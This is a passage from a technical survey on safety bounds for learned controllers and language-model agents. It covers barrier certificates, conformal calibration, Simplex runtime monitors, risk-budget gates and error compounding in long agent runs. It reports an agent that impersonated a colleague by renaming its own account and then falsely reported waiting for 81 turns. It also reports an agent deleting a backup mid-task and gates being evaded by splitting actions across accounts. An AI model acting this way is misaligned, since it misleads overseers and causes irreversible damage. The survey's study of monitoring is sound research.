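A fixed division of the risk budget among stages can also reject a system whose total risk is acceptable. On GSM8K with a budget of 25%, the stage risks added up to 18%, but the cascade failed certification. Its third stage had a measured risk of 3.12% against a limit of 3.07%, which was one wrong answer too many.

### Certificates for random disturbances

Conformal methods need no equations of motion. A designer who has the equations and knows the distribution of the disturbances can instead look for a function B of the state with these properties:

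- B is never negative.
- B is at most η at the start of a run.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B one step later is no higher than its present value.

A quantity that never rises on average is called a *supermartingale*. If each run stops as soon as B reaches 1, the average of B over all runs stays at or below η. Every stopped run has a value of at least 1, and no run has a negative value, so the share of stopped runs cannot exceed η. With η = 0.05, the risk is at most 5%, however long the run. This bound on the share of stopped runs is Ville's inequality. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a more general form, in which the probability of exceeding a level is at most the starting value divided by that level.

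Often no useful function meets the last condition. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) relaxes it and obtains bounds for a finite horizon. If B may rise by up to β per step on average, the same argument gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ η + βT.

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0008, this is 5% for 50 steps and 81% for 1,000.

The loop xₜ₊₁ = 0.7xₜ + wₜ starts at zero and becomes unsafe when |x| reaches 2. The disturbance w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. With B = x²/4, the expected next value is 0.49B + 0.0025, so B rises by at most 0.0025 per step on average. This bounds the probability of becoming unsafe at 12.5% over 50 steps, and the bound reaches 100% at 400 steps. With B = x⁴/16, the largest average rise is 0.000037, and the 50-step bound falls to about 0.18%. The real risk is much smaller, because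 the limit is about 14 long-run standard deviations of x from zero. A valid B can therefore give a loose bound, as can a valid metric in contraction theory.

No function can remove the dependence on T in this example. A normally distributed disturbance has no maximum, so every step has a tiny probability of a shock large enough to cause failure, and the loop will eventually fail. A constant bound below 100% on the failure probability is possible only if the disturbances are limited in size or become weaker near the target.

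The conditions concern only one step at a time, so the designer does not have to follow the system through time, which also avoids the wrapping effect (*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, 2022). But the conditions must hold at every state in the region. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) represents B with a neural network and checks it with the kind of bounds that network verifiers use. Penalties during training and checks at sampled states give no guarantee (*Training with Hard Constraints*, 2026). The bound also depends on the assumed disturbances. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses monitors to test neural certificates under disturbances of several strengths.

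### When the calibration runs do not match

The main objection to conformal guarantees is that conditions in use may differ from those during calibration. Li tested this by calibrating the first stage on one traffic collection and using it on the other. The true label was missing from the prediction set in all 2,000 test cases, for every model and in both directions, although the budget allowed each stage to fail in at most 5% of cases. Two of the models still ranked the correct label first in 77% and 78% of cases.

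During calibration, the models assigned their answers probabilities close to 100%, so the calibrated threshold excluded any label with a slightly lower probability. In one case, a label needed a probability of at least 98.8% to be included, but the true label never got more than 86.6% on the new traffic. The guarantee did not reveal the problem, but an operator could have noticed it without knowing the true labels, because between 96% and 100% of the label sets were empty.

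*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) is designed to allow for such changes in language-model agents that retrieve documents and use tools. It treats each whole run as one calibration example, gives more weight to examples similar to the present runs, and adds an allowance for the remaining difference. In a test with harder document retrieval, calibrating only the final answer gave a risk of 32%, against a target of 8%. Calibrating the whole run reduced the risk to nearly zero, but raised the share of runs the system refused or escalated from 45% to 69%.

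The allowance was too large to be useful. In a separate stress test, its median value after the change was 0.675, while the observed risk was 0.003. Opoku and Banahene present it as a warning signal, not an exact guarantee. The allowance also assumes that runs with similar measured features have similar risks, which may be false if the features leave out an important cause of risk.

### Controllers that change their own data

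A controller that uses a calibrated margin behaves differently from the controller that produced the calibration runs. Calafiore's planner is a mild example, because it chooses its own commands but was calibrated on runs with random ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the change makes the controller unsafe.

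The real plant is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, but the model is dx/dt = u, so the model has the wrong sign for the effect of the command u. The system is safe while x is at least zero. During calibration, u is a fixed negative number, so x rises and every run is safe. The calibration gives a margin r for the model's error. The new controller chooses commands that would keep x from falling below zero even if the model were wrong by r. At x = 0, this requires u to be at least r. In the real plant, a positive command makes x fall, so the system becomes unsafe. The model's error at x = 0 is 2u, which is at least twice the margin. Calibrating again with a larger margin does not help, because the larger margin requires a larger command.

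Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues respond by changing the controller in small stages. Before each change, they calculate how much it could increase the model's error and add that amount to the margin. They then collect new calibration runs with the updated controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same approach for a robot whose behaviour changes how pedestrians react to it. The calculation depends on how far a change in the controller can shift the whole run. In a loop that expands errors, this shift can probably grow exponentially with the horizon, as the distance bounds do, which would permit only tiny changes to the controller.

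*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead looks for a margin that stays the same when it is recalibrated with the resulting controller. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), work of this kind proves that repeated calibration converges if each repetition is a contraction, but does not guarantee safety after every update.

During use, adaptive conformal methods raise the limit after an error exceeds it and lower it otherwise. They can follow arbitrary changes in the data, but they guarantee only the long-run average rate at which errors exceed the limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that a long-run average generally does not guarantee any particular probability that a run is safe. For example, if errors exceed the limit at 5% of steps, a 50-step run contains 2.5 such errors on average, and almost every run could contain at least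 one.

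## What does a runtime monitor add to the budget?

A monitor with a fallback controller shortens the time over which errors can grow. Instead of covering the whole run, an error bound only has to cover the delay between a fault and the fallback's takeover, which may be a few steps. But the designer then has to budget for late, missed and false alarms.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. Seto, Krogh and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for upgrading control software while the system runs. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the learned controller normally runs the machine and that the fallback, once the monitor switches to it, often just stops the machine.

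The proof has to cover only the fallback controller and the switching rule, not the much larger learned controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted the design to neural controllers, aiming to keep the guarantee without losing too much performance.

The switching rule depends on the fallback's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the fallback is guaranteed to bring the plant back to its target. The fallback has to take over before the state leaves this region. Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to compute this region for a pole balanced on a rotating arm. For a rover, whose hazards are hard to write as equations, they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and set a minimum distance from obstacles.

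The monitor may also give control back to the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make the loop unstable even if each works well alone. A common precaution is to use two thresholds. For example, the monitor could switch to the fallback when the state reaches 0.2 and switch back only when it falls to 0.1.

### Bounding the error between fault and takeover

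Suppose the plant multiplies the state by at most L at each step, and a faulty controller adds at most d. If the state is at most r when the alarm sounds and the takeover takes D steps, the recursion for accumulated error gives

|x| ≤ Lᴰr + d(Lᴰ − 1)/(L − 1).

This is the same formula as for a whole run, with the delay D in place of the horizon T and an extra term for the state at the alarm.

Suppose the plant is xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, the alarm sounds at 0.2, and the faulty input is at most 0.05 in size. The fallback can use inputs of up to 0.2 in size. It can reduce a positive state x only if 1.2x − 0.2 < x, so it can recover only from states below 1.

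| Delay in steps | Largest possible state at takeover | Can the fallback recover? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | yes |
| 4 | 0.68 | yes |
| 5 | 0.87 | yes |
| 6 | 1.09 | no |

With a delay of five steps, the state never exceeds 0.87, no matter how long the run is, as long as every alarm comes on time. Without a monitor, a constant faulty input of 0.05 would push the state from zero to about 2,275 in 50 steps.

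The time available for the takeover depends on the learned controller's input limit. If a faulty controller could also use inputs of up to 0.2, the state could reach 1.07 after three steps, so the takeover would have to finish within two. But with the smaller limit of 0.05, the learned controller can only stabilise states below 0.25.

### What counts as delay

The delay has to include the time between measurements. If one reading is just below 0.2, the state can reach 0.29 by the next reading, when the alarm sounds. Five more steps would take it to 1.09.

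Many monitors use several recent measurements to reduce noise, which adds to the delay. Al-Eryani (2026) notes in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that an estimator that reads a window of measurements may only recover the state at the start of the window. With a four-measurement window, this delay would use up three of the five steps.

Computing time can be a smaller problem. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a robot's monitor needed about 27 milliseconds per check. It ran while the robot was moving, left about 72 milliseconds of each control period free, and missed no deadlines in 500 measured steps. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report that their switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A guarantee has to use the worst case,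 which is almost 150 times the average but still less than a tenth of the control period.

### How large a region the fallback can cover

The permitted delay also depends on how much of the fallback's region the designer can prove. If the proof in the worked example covered only states below 0.8, the fallback would have to take over within four steps. To keep a five-step delay, the alarm would have to sound at 0.17 instead of 0.2. A loose proof makes the monitor interrupt the learned controller more often than necessary.

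Jäger and colleagues try to enlarge the proven region by combining two methods from earlier sections. They use contraction to certify a core region around the target, then use Taylor models to find other states from which the fallback will reach the core. Their example is a robot following a path, where the error has only two variables, sideways distance and heading. The analysis is also easier than for a learned loop because the fallback is a conventional controller. They do the heavy calculations before the run and let the monitor choose among several fallbacks with different regions.

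The fallback may also have to recover quickly. In the worked example, it needs ten steps to bring the state from 0.87 back below 0.2, compared with six from 0.68. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, write that existing fallback design methods don't set a deadline for recovery. Their method converts a deadline into a required rate of decrease for a Lyapunov function V and looks for the largest invariant set that fits inside the safe region. For example, to shrink the deviation, measured by the square root of V, to 2% of its initial size within 20 steps, V must fall by about 32% at every step. The method applies to linear models of the plant, so the designer must still account for the difference between the model and the real machine.

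### Missed and late alarms

If the monitor misses a fault, the delay bound does not apply. Suppose a fault starts at 0.1% of steps and the monitor misses 1% of faults. The probability that a missed fault starts at a given step is then one in 100,000, so by the union bound the risk of a missed fault is at most 10% over 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps a second. The monitor still helps a lot, because a run of this length contains ten faults on average and, without a monitor, would almost certainly fail if every fault were fatal.

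Reducing the risk to 0.1% per run would require a miss rate of 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test faults with no misses. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which checks a neural network used for driving, caught 29 of 31 failures. With so few tests, its true miss rate could be as high as 19%.

A late alarm can be as harmful as a missed one. By Al-Eryani's account, Sylvester Kaczmarek's article *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. Kaczmarek measures the monitor's rates of missed and false alarms and the distribution of its detection delay, then derives a bound on the probability of failure over a finite horizon.

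The worked example shows why the bound has to use the whole distribution of delays. The fallback can recover only if it takes over within five steps, so any longer delay counts as a miss. If the monitor misses 1% of faults and responds too late to another 2%, the late responses raise the risk over 10,000 steps from 10% to 30%. This can happen even if the average delay is three steps.

Monitors that look for statistical evidence can be very slow. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* reports a test in which the fault recurred in a ring-shaped region, and two versions of a monitor had median delays of 640 and 2,360 steps. Such a monitor may detect that a certificate's assumptions no longer hold, but it could not protect a plant that becomes unrecoverable after six steps.

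Adding a second monitor and switching when either one raises an alarm reduces the miss rate. If two monitors each miss 1% of faults independently, the risk over 10,000 steps falls from 10% to 0.1%. With the correlation of 0.3 from Li's backup example, it falls only to about 3%. The second monitor also adds its own false alarms.

### False alarms

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers at least one alarm. This risk can be high even when the false-alarm rate per step is low. If each step independently has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a safe run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

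*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes a monitor that accumulates evidence that the state violates a barrier certificate's condition on average change. If the condition holds, the probability of a false alarm during the whole run stays below a chosen level, no matter when the run stops. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the designer must still find out how quickly the monitor detects a real violation.

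The other way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but Al-Eryani points out that this uses the same budget as the delay. Suppose the readings in the worked example have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Raising the threshold by three standard deviations, from 0.2 to 0.26, would prevent most false alarms caused by noise. But the state could then reach 1.02 after five steps, which is too far for the fallback to recover. This calculation also assumes the errors are random. An attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe run and an unsafe one look identical to the monitor.

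A false alarm can itself be dangerous, for example if it makes a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway. *Taming Silent Failures* reports no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but this shows only that the rate is below 3.6% per scenario, with 95% confidence.

### Keeping a fallback available

The Simplex guarantee depends on the fallback being safe when the alarm sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. If the camera network fails, the obvious fallback is to land, but that may be unsafe because the drone could be above trees or a road.

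The controller makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera. The fallback plan uses only measurements that will still be reliable if the network fails, and it must end in a *recovery set*, where the machine can stay safe without the camera. For the drone, this could mean standing still on suitable ground. The planner changes the normal plan only as much as needed to ensure that a fallback plan always exists, so the drone might take a slightly longer route over open fields.

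The designer also chooses how much error in the network's estimates the normal plan should tolerate. A larger tolerance makes the plan more cautious, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often. The monitor must detect errors beyond this tolerance. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold by conformal calibration on complete runs, so the limit on missed faults covers the whole run. The guarantee holds even if the monitor's warning score is a poor indicator of error, but the monitor then has to raise more alarms.

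The test used a simulated aircraft steering along a runway by camera. Its network had learned from images taken on clear mornings. Without the method, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs after it began to rain. Calibrating the monitor for the new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network, and the monitor raised few false alarms. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires calibration runs that match the conditions in use.

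### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions of an existing proof still hold. For example, a monitor that estimated friction during a drive could show when the cruise-control proofs by Tran and colleagues no longer apply.

A proof usually has several assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how to combine monitors that each estimate the probability that one assumption holds. If the proof needs all the assumptions, one option is to multiply the estimates, so two estimates of 90% give 81%.

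Multiplying the two probabilities gives the exact probability that both assumptions hold if the assumptions are independent. Without independence, if each assumption has a 90% probability, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The possible error is larger when the estimates are low. If each is 50%, the product is 25%, but the two assumptions may never hold together. Ruchkin and colleagues assume that the assumptions are independent given the observations, and they prove a limit on how far the product can overstate the real probability.

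Their other main option is a weighted average. They bound its average error but not its overconfidence, which can be large. If the estimated probabilities of two assumptions are 99% and 50%, an equally weighted average gives 74.5%, although the probability that both hold cannot exceed 50%.

The combined figure predicts safety only if most safe runs satisfy the assumptions and violating them usually leads to failure. If the proof assumes perfect sensors, for example, the monitor will raise alarms almost constantly, even when the machine is safe. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety better than any individual monitor.

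### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm may be useless if nothing can still prevent the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether failure could still be prevented for two networks that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They saved the complete simulation state every eight or ten steps. After a run, they returned to each saved state many times and either continued as before or tried a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes releases the object, and pulls back. They called a state recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of success from it.

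In the main test of one network, 66 runs failed, and only 14 of them contained a state from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With the scripted recovery also available, 34 of the failed runs contained a recoverable state. The last recoverable state typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that looked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. In other tests, the recovery script made things worse. For a deliberately weakened controller, it reduced recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43.

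When continuing was the only option, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the runs where the two could be compared. The monitors may be only partly responsible, because many failures became unavoidable early in the run, and alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of the first network's recoverable failures.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using, if each alarm stops the run and resets the robot. They used one reset as the unit and counted a typical successful run as 0.1. In the main test, about 14% of runs failed. Stopping a failed run immediately saves 220 steps, or about 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds about 1.3 resets, because the robot has to reset and complete the task again. There are 6.3 successful runs for every failed one, so even a detector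 that catches every failure immediately breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 0.23/(1.3 × 6.3), or about 2.8%. The limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3% across both networks and different assumptions about when false alarms occur.

The progress monitor caught 88% of the first network's failures, but so late that its break-even rate was only 1.0% of successful runs. It interrupted 7.25% of them, so using it cost more than never intervening. Stopping every run at step 168 also cost less than using this monitor. In the main tests, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening, although one reduced costs in some tests of weakened controllers, which failed more often.

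This result applies only to failures that waste time, because every failed run in the study ran out of time and nothing broke. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and an immediate alarm prevented that damage, the same formula would raise the limit for a perfect detector from about 3% to 13%. A machine that can injure someone justifies far more false alarms.

*Dual Stress* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a simulated vehicle, where braking after an alarm avoided 82 of 85 collisions. However, the researchers had not yet tested the same braking at times without an alarm, so the result does not show how much the alarms' timing contributed. The study's two kinds of alarm overlapped heavily when the sensors worked well but caught different dangerous situations when the sensor data were badly degraded, which is when a second monitor is most useful.

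### Gates that keep a running account

A monitor can also check each action before the machine carries it out. This kind of monitor, called a *gate*, starts with a risk budget for the run and estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the gate refuses the action. Otherwise, it allows the action and subtracts the estimate from the budget.

Such an account is more flexible than a fixed share for every step, since later steps can use whatever the early steps leave over. It would have avoided the problem in the cascade Sun and colleagues tested, where one stage exceeded its fixed share by one wrong answer.

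Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a guarantee for such a gate. Chen measures an action's risk against a safe alternative fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The risk of sending the email is the extra risk of loss compared with saving the draft, and the gate counts actions that reduce risk as zero risk. When the gate refuses an action, it can block the action, use the safe alternative or ask a person.

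Let B₀ be the starting budget and c̄ₜ an upper estimate of the risk of action t. The gate allows the action only if c̄ₜ is at most the remaining budget, so the estimates for all allowed actions add up to at most B₀. If every estimate is at least the true risk, the true risks also add up to at most B₀. If that condition holds for all the estimates together with probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The proof requires no Lipschitz constant or limit on the number of steps.

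Finding estimates that meet this condition is the difficult part. If every true risk is twice its estimate, the gate can allow twice the intended total. Conformal calibration can supply upper estimates, but the gate may change which actions the agent chooses and so make the calibration data out of date. Chen leaves this problem to other methods.

The account must also cover all related actions. Suppose the charge for a total exposure of E is E². One payment of 10 then adds a charge of 100. Two payments of 5 add charges of 25 and 75, which also total 100. But if an agent can make the two payments through separate accounts, each adds a charge of 25, for a total of only 50. Chen proves that splitting an action within one account does not reduce the total charge and notes that the result does not extend across accounts. The designer therefore has to put sessions, companies and agents that act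 together under one account.

Estimates that are too high make the gate stop the agent too early. With a budget of 5% and an estimated risk of 0.1% per action, the gate allows 50 actions and then refuses everything with a positive estimate. If the true risk is only 0.01% per action, the agent has used just a tenth of the budget by then. Chen warns that an agent may end up refusing to act when it has no less risky way to do its task. Chen also doesn't claim that the gate improves the agent's results, since limiting some risks can lead to worse outcomes elsewhere.

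Refusal is not inevitable in practice. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running account of risk for language-model agents. Before each step, the system generates several possible outputs and scores their risk with fixed rules and a language model. It then compares an average of the scores, weighted towards the worst, with the remaining budget. With one model, attacks hidden in material the agent reads succeeded 14% of the time, down from 45.5%, while performance without attacks rose slightly, from 55.5% to 58.25%. These results are encouraging, but Chen's guarantee does not apply because nobody has shown that the scores are upper limits on the real risk.

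A gate can also control only the risks it can observe before the action, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) adds that delayed information cannot repair an irreversible action. In a physical control loop, the gate's safe alternative has to be a fallback controller, because a moving car keeps moving even if the gate blocks an action. The car must still be within that controller's region of attraction when the budget runs out.

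## Do these bounds carry over to long chains of language-model steps?

Bounds on the probability of failure carry over to language-model chains better than bounds on distance. A distance bound needs a measure of how far apart two texts are, and researchers have no such measure that reliably tracks whether a text is right. A probability bound doesn't need one, but a step's error rate can change when the step becomes part of a longer task. Unlike the state of a car, a step of text can be exactly right, so a check after each step can remove an error completely instead of only shrinking it.

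### The distance between two texts

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. Its state includes everything it has read and written so far, the files it has changed, and its effects on other systems. To apply the recursion for accumulated error, an engineer needs a way to measure the distance between two such states.

Counting changed characters can be a poor way to measure the size of an error in a language model's output, because a small change can have a large effect. The command `rm -r build/old` deletes the folder "old" inside the folder "build". With one extra space, `rm -r build /old` deletes all of "build" and a different folder, `/old`, so every later step that needs the deleted files will fail. Two programs can also differ in every line and still give the same results.

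Another option is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The two kinds of distance can give different results for the same chain. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the overlap in wording between turns generally rose during a conversation, while the similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed groups of interacting models for 1,000 rounds and could predict from the early rounds the final embedding distance between the text and its starting point. But a chain that settles down in embedding distance may still have reached a wrong answer.

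For a model that reads retrieved documents, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct documents across two sets that appear in both. If two sets of ten documents share nine, the distance is 0.18, whether the tenth document is irrelevant or the only one with the answer.

Even a complete, undamaged log can contain a false belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

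The crudest distance avoids these difficulties. It is 0 if two states are identical and 1 if they differ. L is then at most 1, because two runs in the same state can separate only through a new error, and two runs that already differ cannot get further apart than 1. ε is the largest probability of a new error at a step, so the recursion gives a bound of Tε after T steps, which is the union bound again. This bound holds for any model, but it counts every difference as a complete failure.

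### Measured and assumed constants

Several recent papers state Lipschitz or contraction bounds for language-model systems, but most assume the values of the constants. *The Verification Tax* (2026) compounds an illustrative constant of 2 over ten reasoning steps to get 1,024, and recommends estimating the real constant before using the bound. It also notes that a discontinuous component, such as a search that returns one document or another, has an infinite constant.

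Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AOI*, analyse agents that repair cloud computing systems and repeatedly summarise what they know. They assume that each summary multiplies the context's distance from a fixed point by a factor below 1 and adds a constant error. This contraction may be undesirable. If the same compressor and fixed point apply to every incident, repeated summarising would make the descriptions of different incidents more alike, and the agents need them to stay different.

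Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, handle randomness by comparing probability distributions over outputs, and they add a slack term for jumps such as cut-off text. In their worked example, two writing modules turn a share e of the required papers into scores of 0.8e and 0.5e, so the constants are 0.8 and 0.5 by construction. Han and colleagues note that published pipelines accept only the task as input. This makes such constants hard to measure in real systems, because a tester cannot feed a middle stage two chosen inputs and compare the results.

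*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), writes out the recursion for reasoning steps but calls it "an analytical scaffold rather than an empirical claim". According to the survey, the results it cites on self-correction and tool use do not establish that reasoning is contractive.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, did measure their constants. They trained three small language models to carry out graph algorithms, such as breadth-first search, on graphs with ten nodes, and measured how strongly each step's output responds to small changes in the embeddings of earlier steps. The resulting bound limits how much a model's loss rises when it reads its own earlier steps instead of correct ones. Over one to six steps, the bound and the actual rise grew together.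 The bound was about 8 times the actual rise for one model and between 100,000 and a million times the actual rise for the other two.

The formula by Li, Duan and colleagues also shows why chains of text are harder to bound than control loops. A language model rereads all its earlier steps, so an old error can affect the current step both directly and through the steps in between. In a control loop, it acts only through the latest state. Suppose each step multiplies an error in any single earlier step by 0.5. In a control loop, an error would shrink to about a thousandth of its size after ten steps. In their formula, an error n steps back is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 19 for n = 10. To stop this growth, a step's sensitivities to all earlier steps must add up to less than 1.

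These constants are the largest values measured in a data set, not certified bounds, so a new input may exceed them. The calculation also treats each output as a weighted average of possible tokens, which changes smoothly, whereas a model in use outputs a single token. The measure was still useful for training, where a method that reduced the sensitivities raised accuracy by 3.5% on average over seven tasks, and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

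Robot controllers are an easier case because their outputs are vectors. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) estimated that one such model amplifies input noise about 49 times. The amplification was the same for 4, 8 and 12 internal reasoning steps, so the constant for each step is about 1.0. This is also a sample estimate, but it suggests that the amplification comes from the fixed parts of the model, not the length of the reasoning.

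### The independent-error model

Most estimates for agents multiply probabilities and ignore distance. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error makes the run fail, then a run of T steps succeeds with probability pᵀ. With 99% accuracy per step, 37% of 100-step runs succeed. For 90% of 1,000-step runs to succeed, the error rate per step has to be about 1 in 10,000.

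In this model, small improvements in per-step accuracy greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Half of all runs get through 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of this model on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord assumed a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, and the horizon for 80% success is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 (about 0.32) times the horizon for 50%.

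The best agent at the time had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Overall, the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Across models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1. Success rates therefore start to fall on shorter tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and then fall more slowly.

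Later analyses fitted curves that allow the hazard to change, and it appeared to decline as a task went on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord accepted this conclusion in 2026 and withdrew the claim that the hazard is constant. But Zhao proves that such curves cannot show what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

For example, suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps on half the tasks and at 0.1% of steps on the other half. On average, 64% of 100-step tasks and 48% of 200-step tasks succeed. If all tasks were equally hard, a 64% success rate at 100 steps would imply only 40% at 200. The hazard seems to decline because most of the hard tasks fail early, although it is constant within each task.

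Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, four successes in four runs are as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría of two versions of METR's data, in which the four-success horizon was shorter by factors of only 2.33 and 2.39. In Zhao's model, this means the hazard rises during a task, roughly as the 0.6th power of elapsed time. The same data can therefore suggest a falling hazard or a rising one, depending on how the analyst allows for differences in difficulty.

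### When a step becomes harder in a longer task

Both readings assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each number is the previous one multiplied by a listed coefficient, plus a second listed coefficient. The model Qwen3-8B computed 24 steps in one version and 48 in the other, with the same first 24 steps in both.

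The first model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Assuming independent errors, its error rate per step was 0.6% in the short task and 1.4% in the long one. Accuracy dropped in this way in all four experiments. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

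The longer lists in the prompt seem to explain most of the effect for Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, doubling the lists while asking for the same 24 results led to a drop of 11.5 points, and asking for 48 results instead of 24 led to a further drop of about one point. So a step's error rate depends on what else is in the prompt. Multiplying the success rates of steps tested in isolation can be too optimistic, and so can adding conformal risk limits calibrated on isolated stages.

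Akshit Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that models do worse on long tasks partly because they read their earlier errors and continue in the same way, according to *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026). If so, errors would cluster, since one error makes the next more likely.

### Recovery and catastrophe

Human labels of individual steps show that errors cluster and that agents can recover from them. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. Depending on the test, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs were wrong. Some of this clustering comes from the labelling rule, which counts every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error.

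On a customer-service test, even successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which about one (8%) was wrong. The assumption that any error ruins the run is therefore too strict for such tasks.

Other errors have effects that later steps cannot repair. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data. Across more than 3,100 runs in four kinds of environment, the paper found that planning errors and forgotten instructions came to dominate as tasks got longer. It also mentions agents that reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely at three moves in a row. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeds at 95% of single moves would complete three in a row in 86% of attempts.

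Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate the logs of 95 failed runs and look for the point at which errors entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate a general recovery rate, but it shows that the information needed to correct an error is often available.

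pᵀ can thus be too low when agents recover and too high when long tasks make each step harder. The union bound still holds if errors are dependent, but only with error rates from runs as long as those in use. Even the existence of a general theory that predicts reliability on long tasks is an open question, according to the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), *The Horizon Gap*.

### Voting at every step

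An engineer can also change the process so that errors do not last. Rocha and colleagues point out that if every stage in the recursion is exact, the total error is zero whatever the Lipschitz constants are. Continuous commands are almost never exact, but a language model naming the next move in a puzzle is often exactly right.

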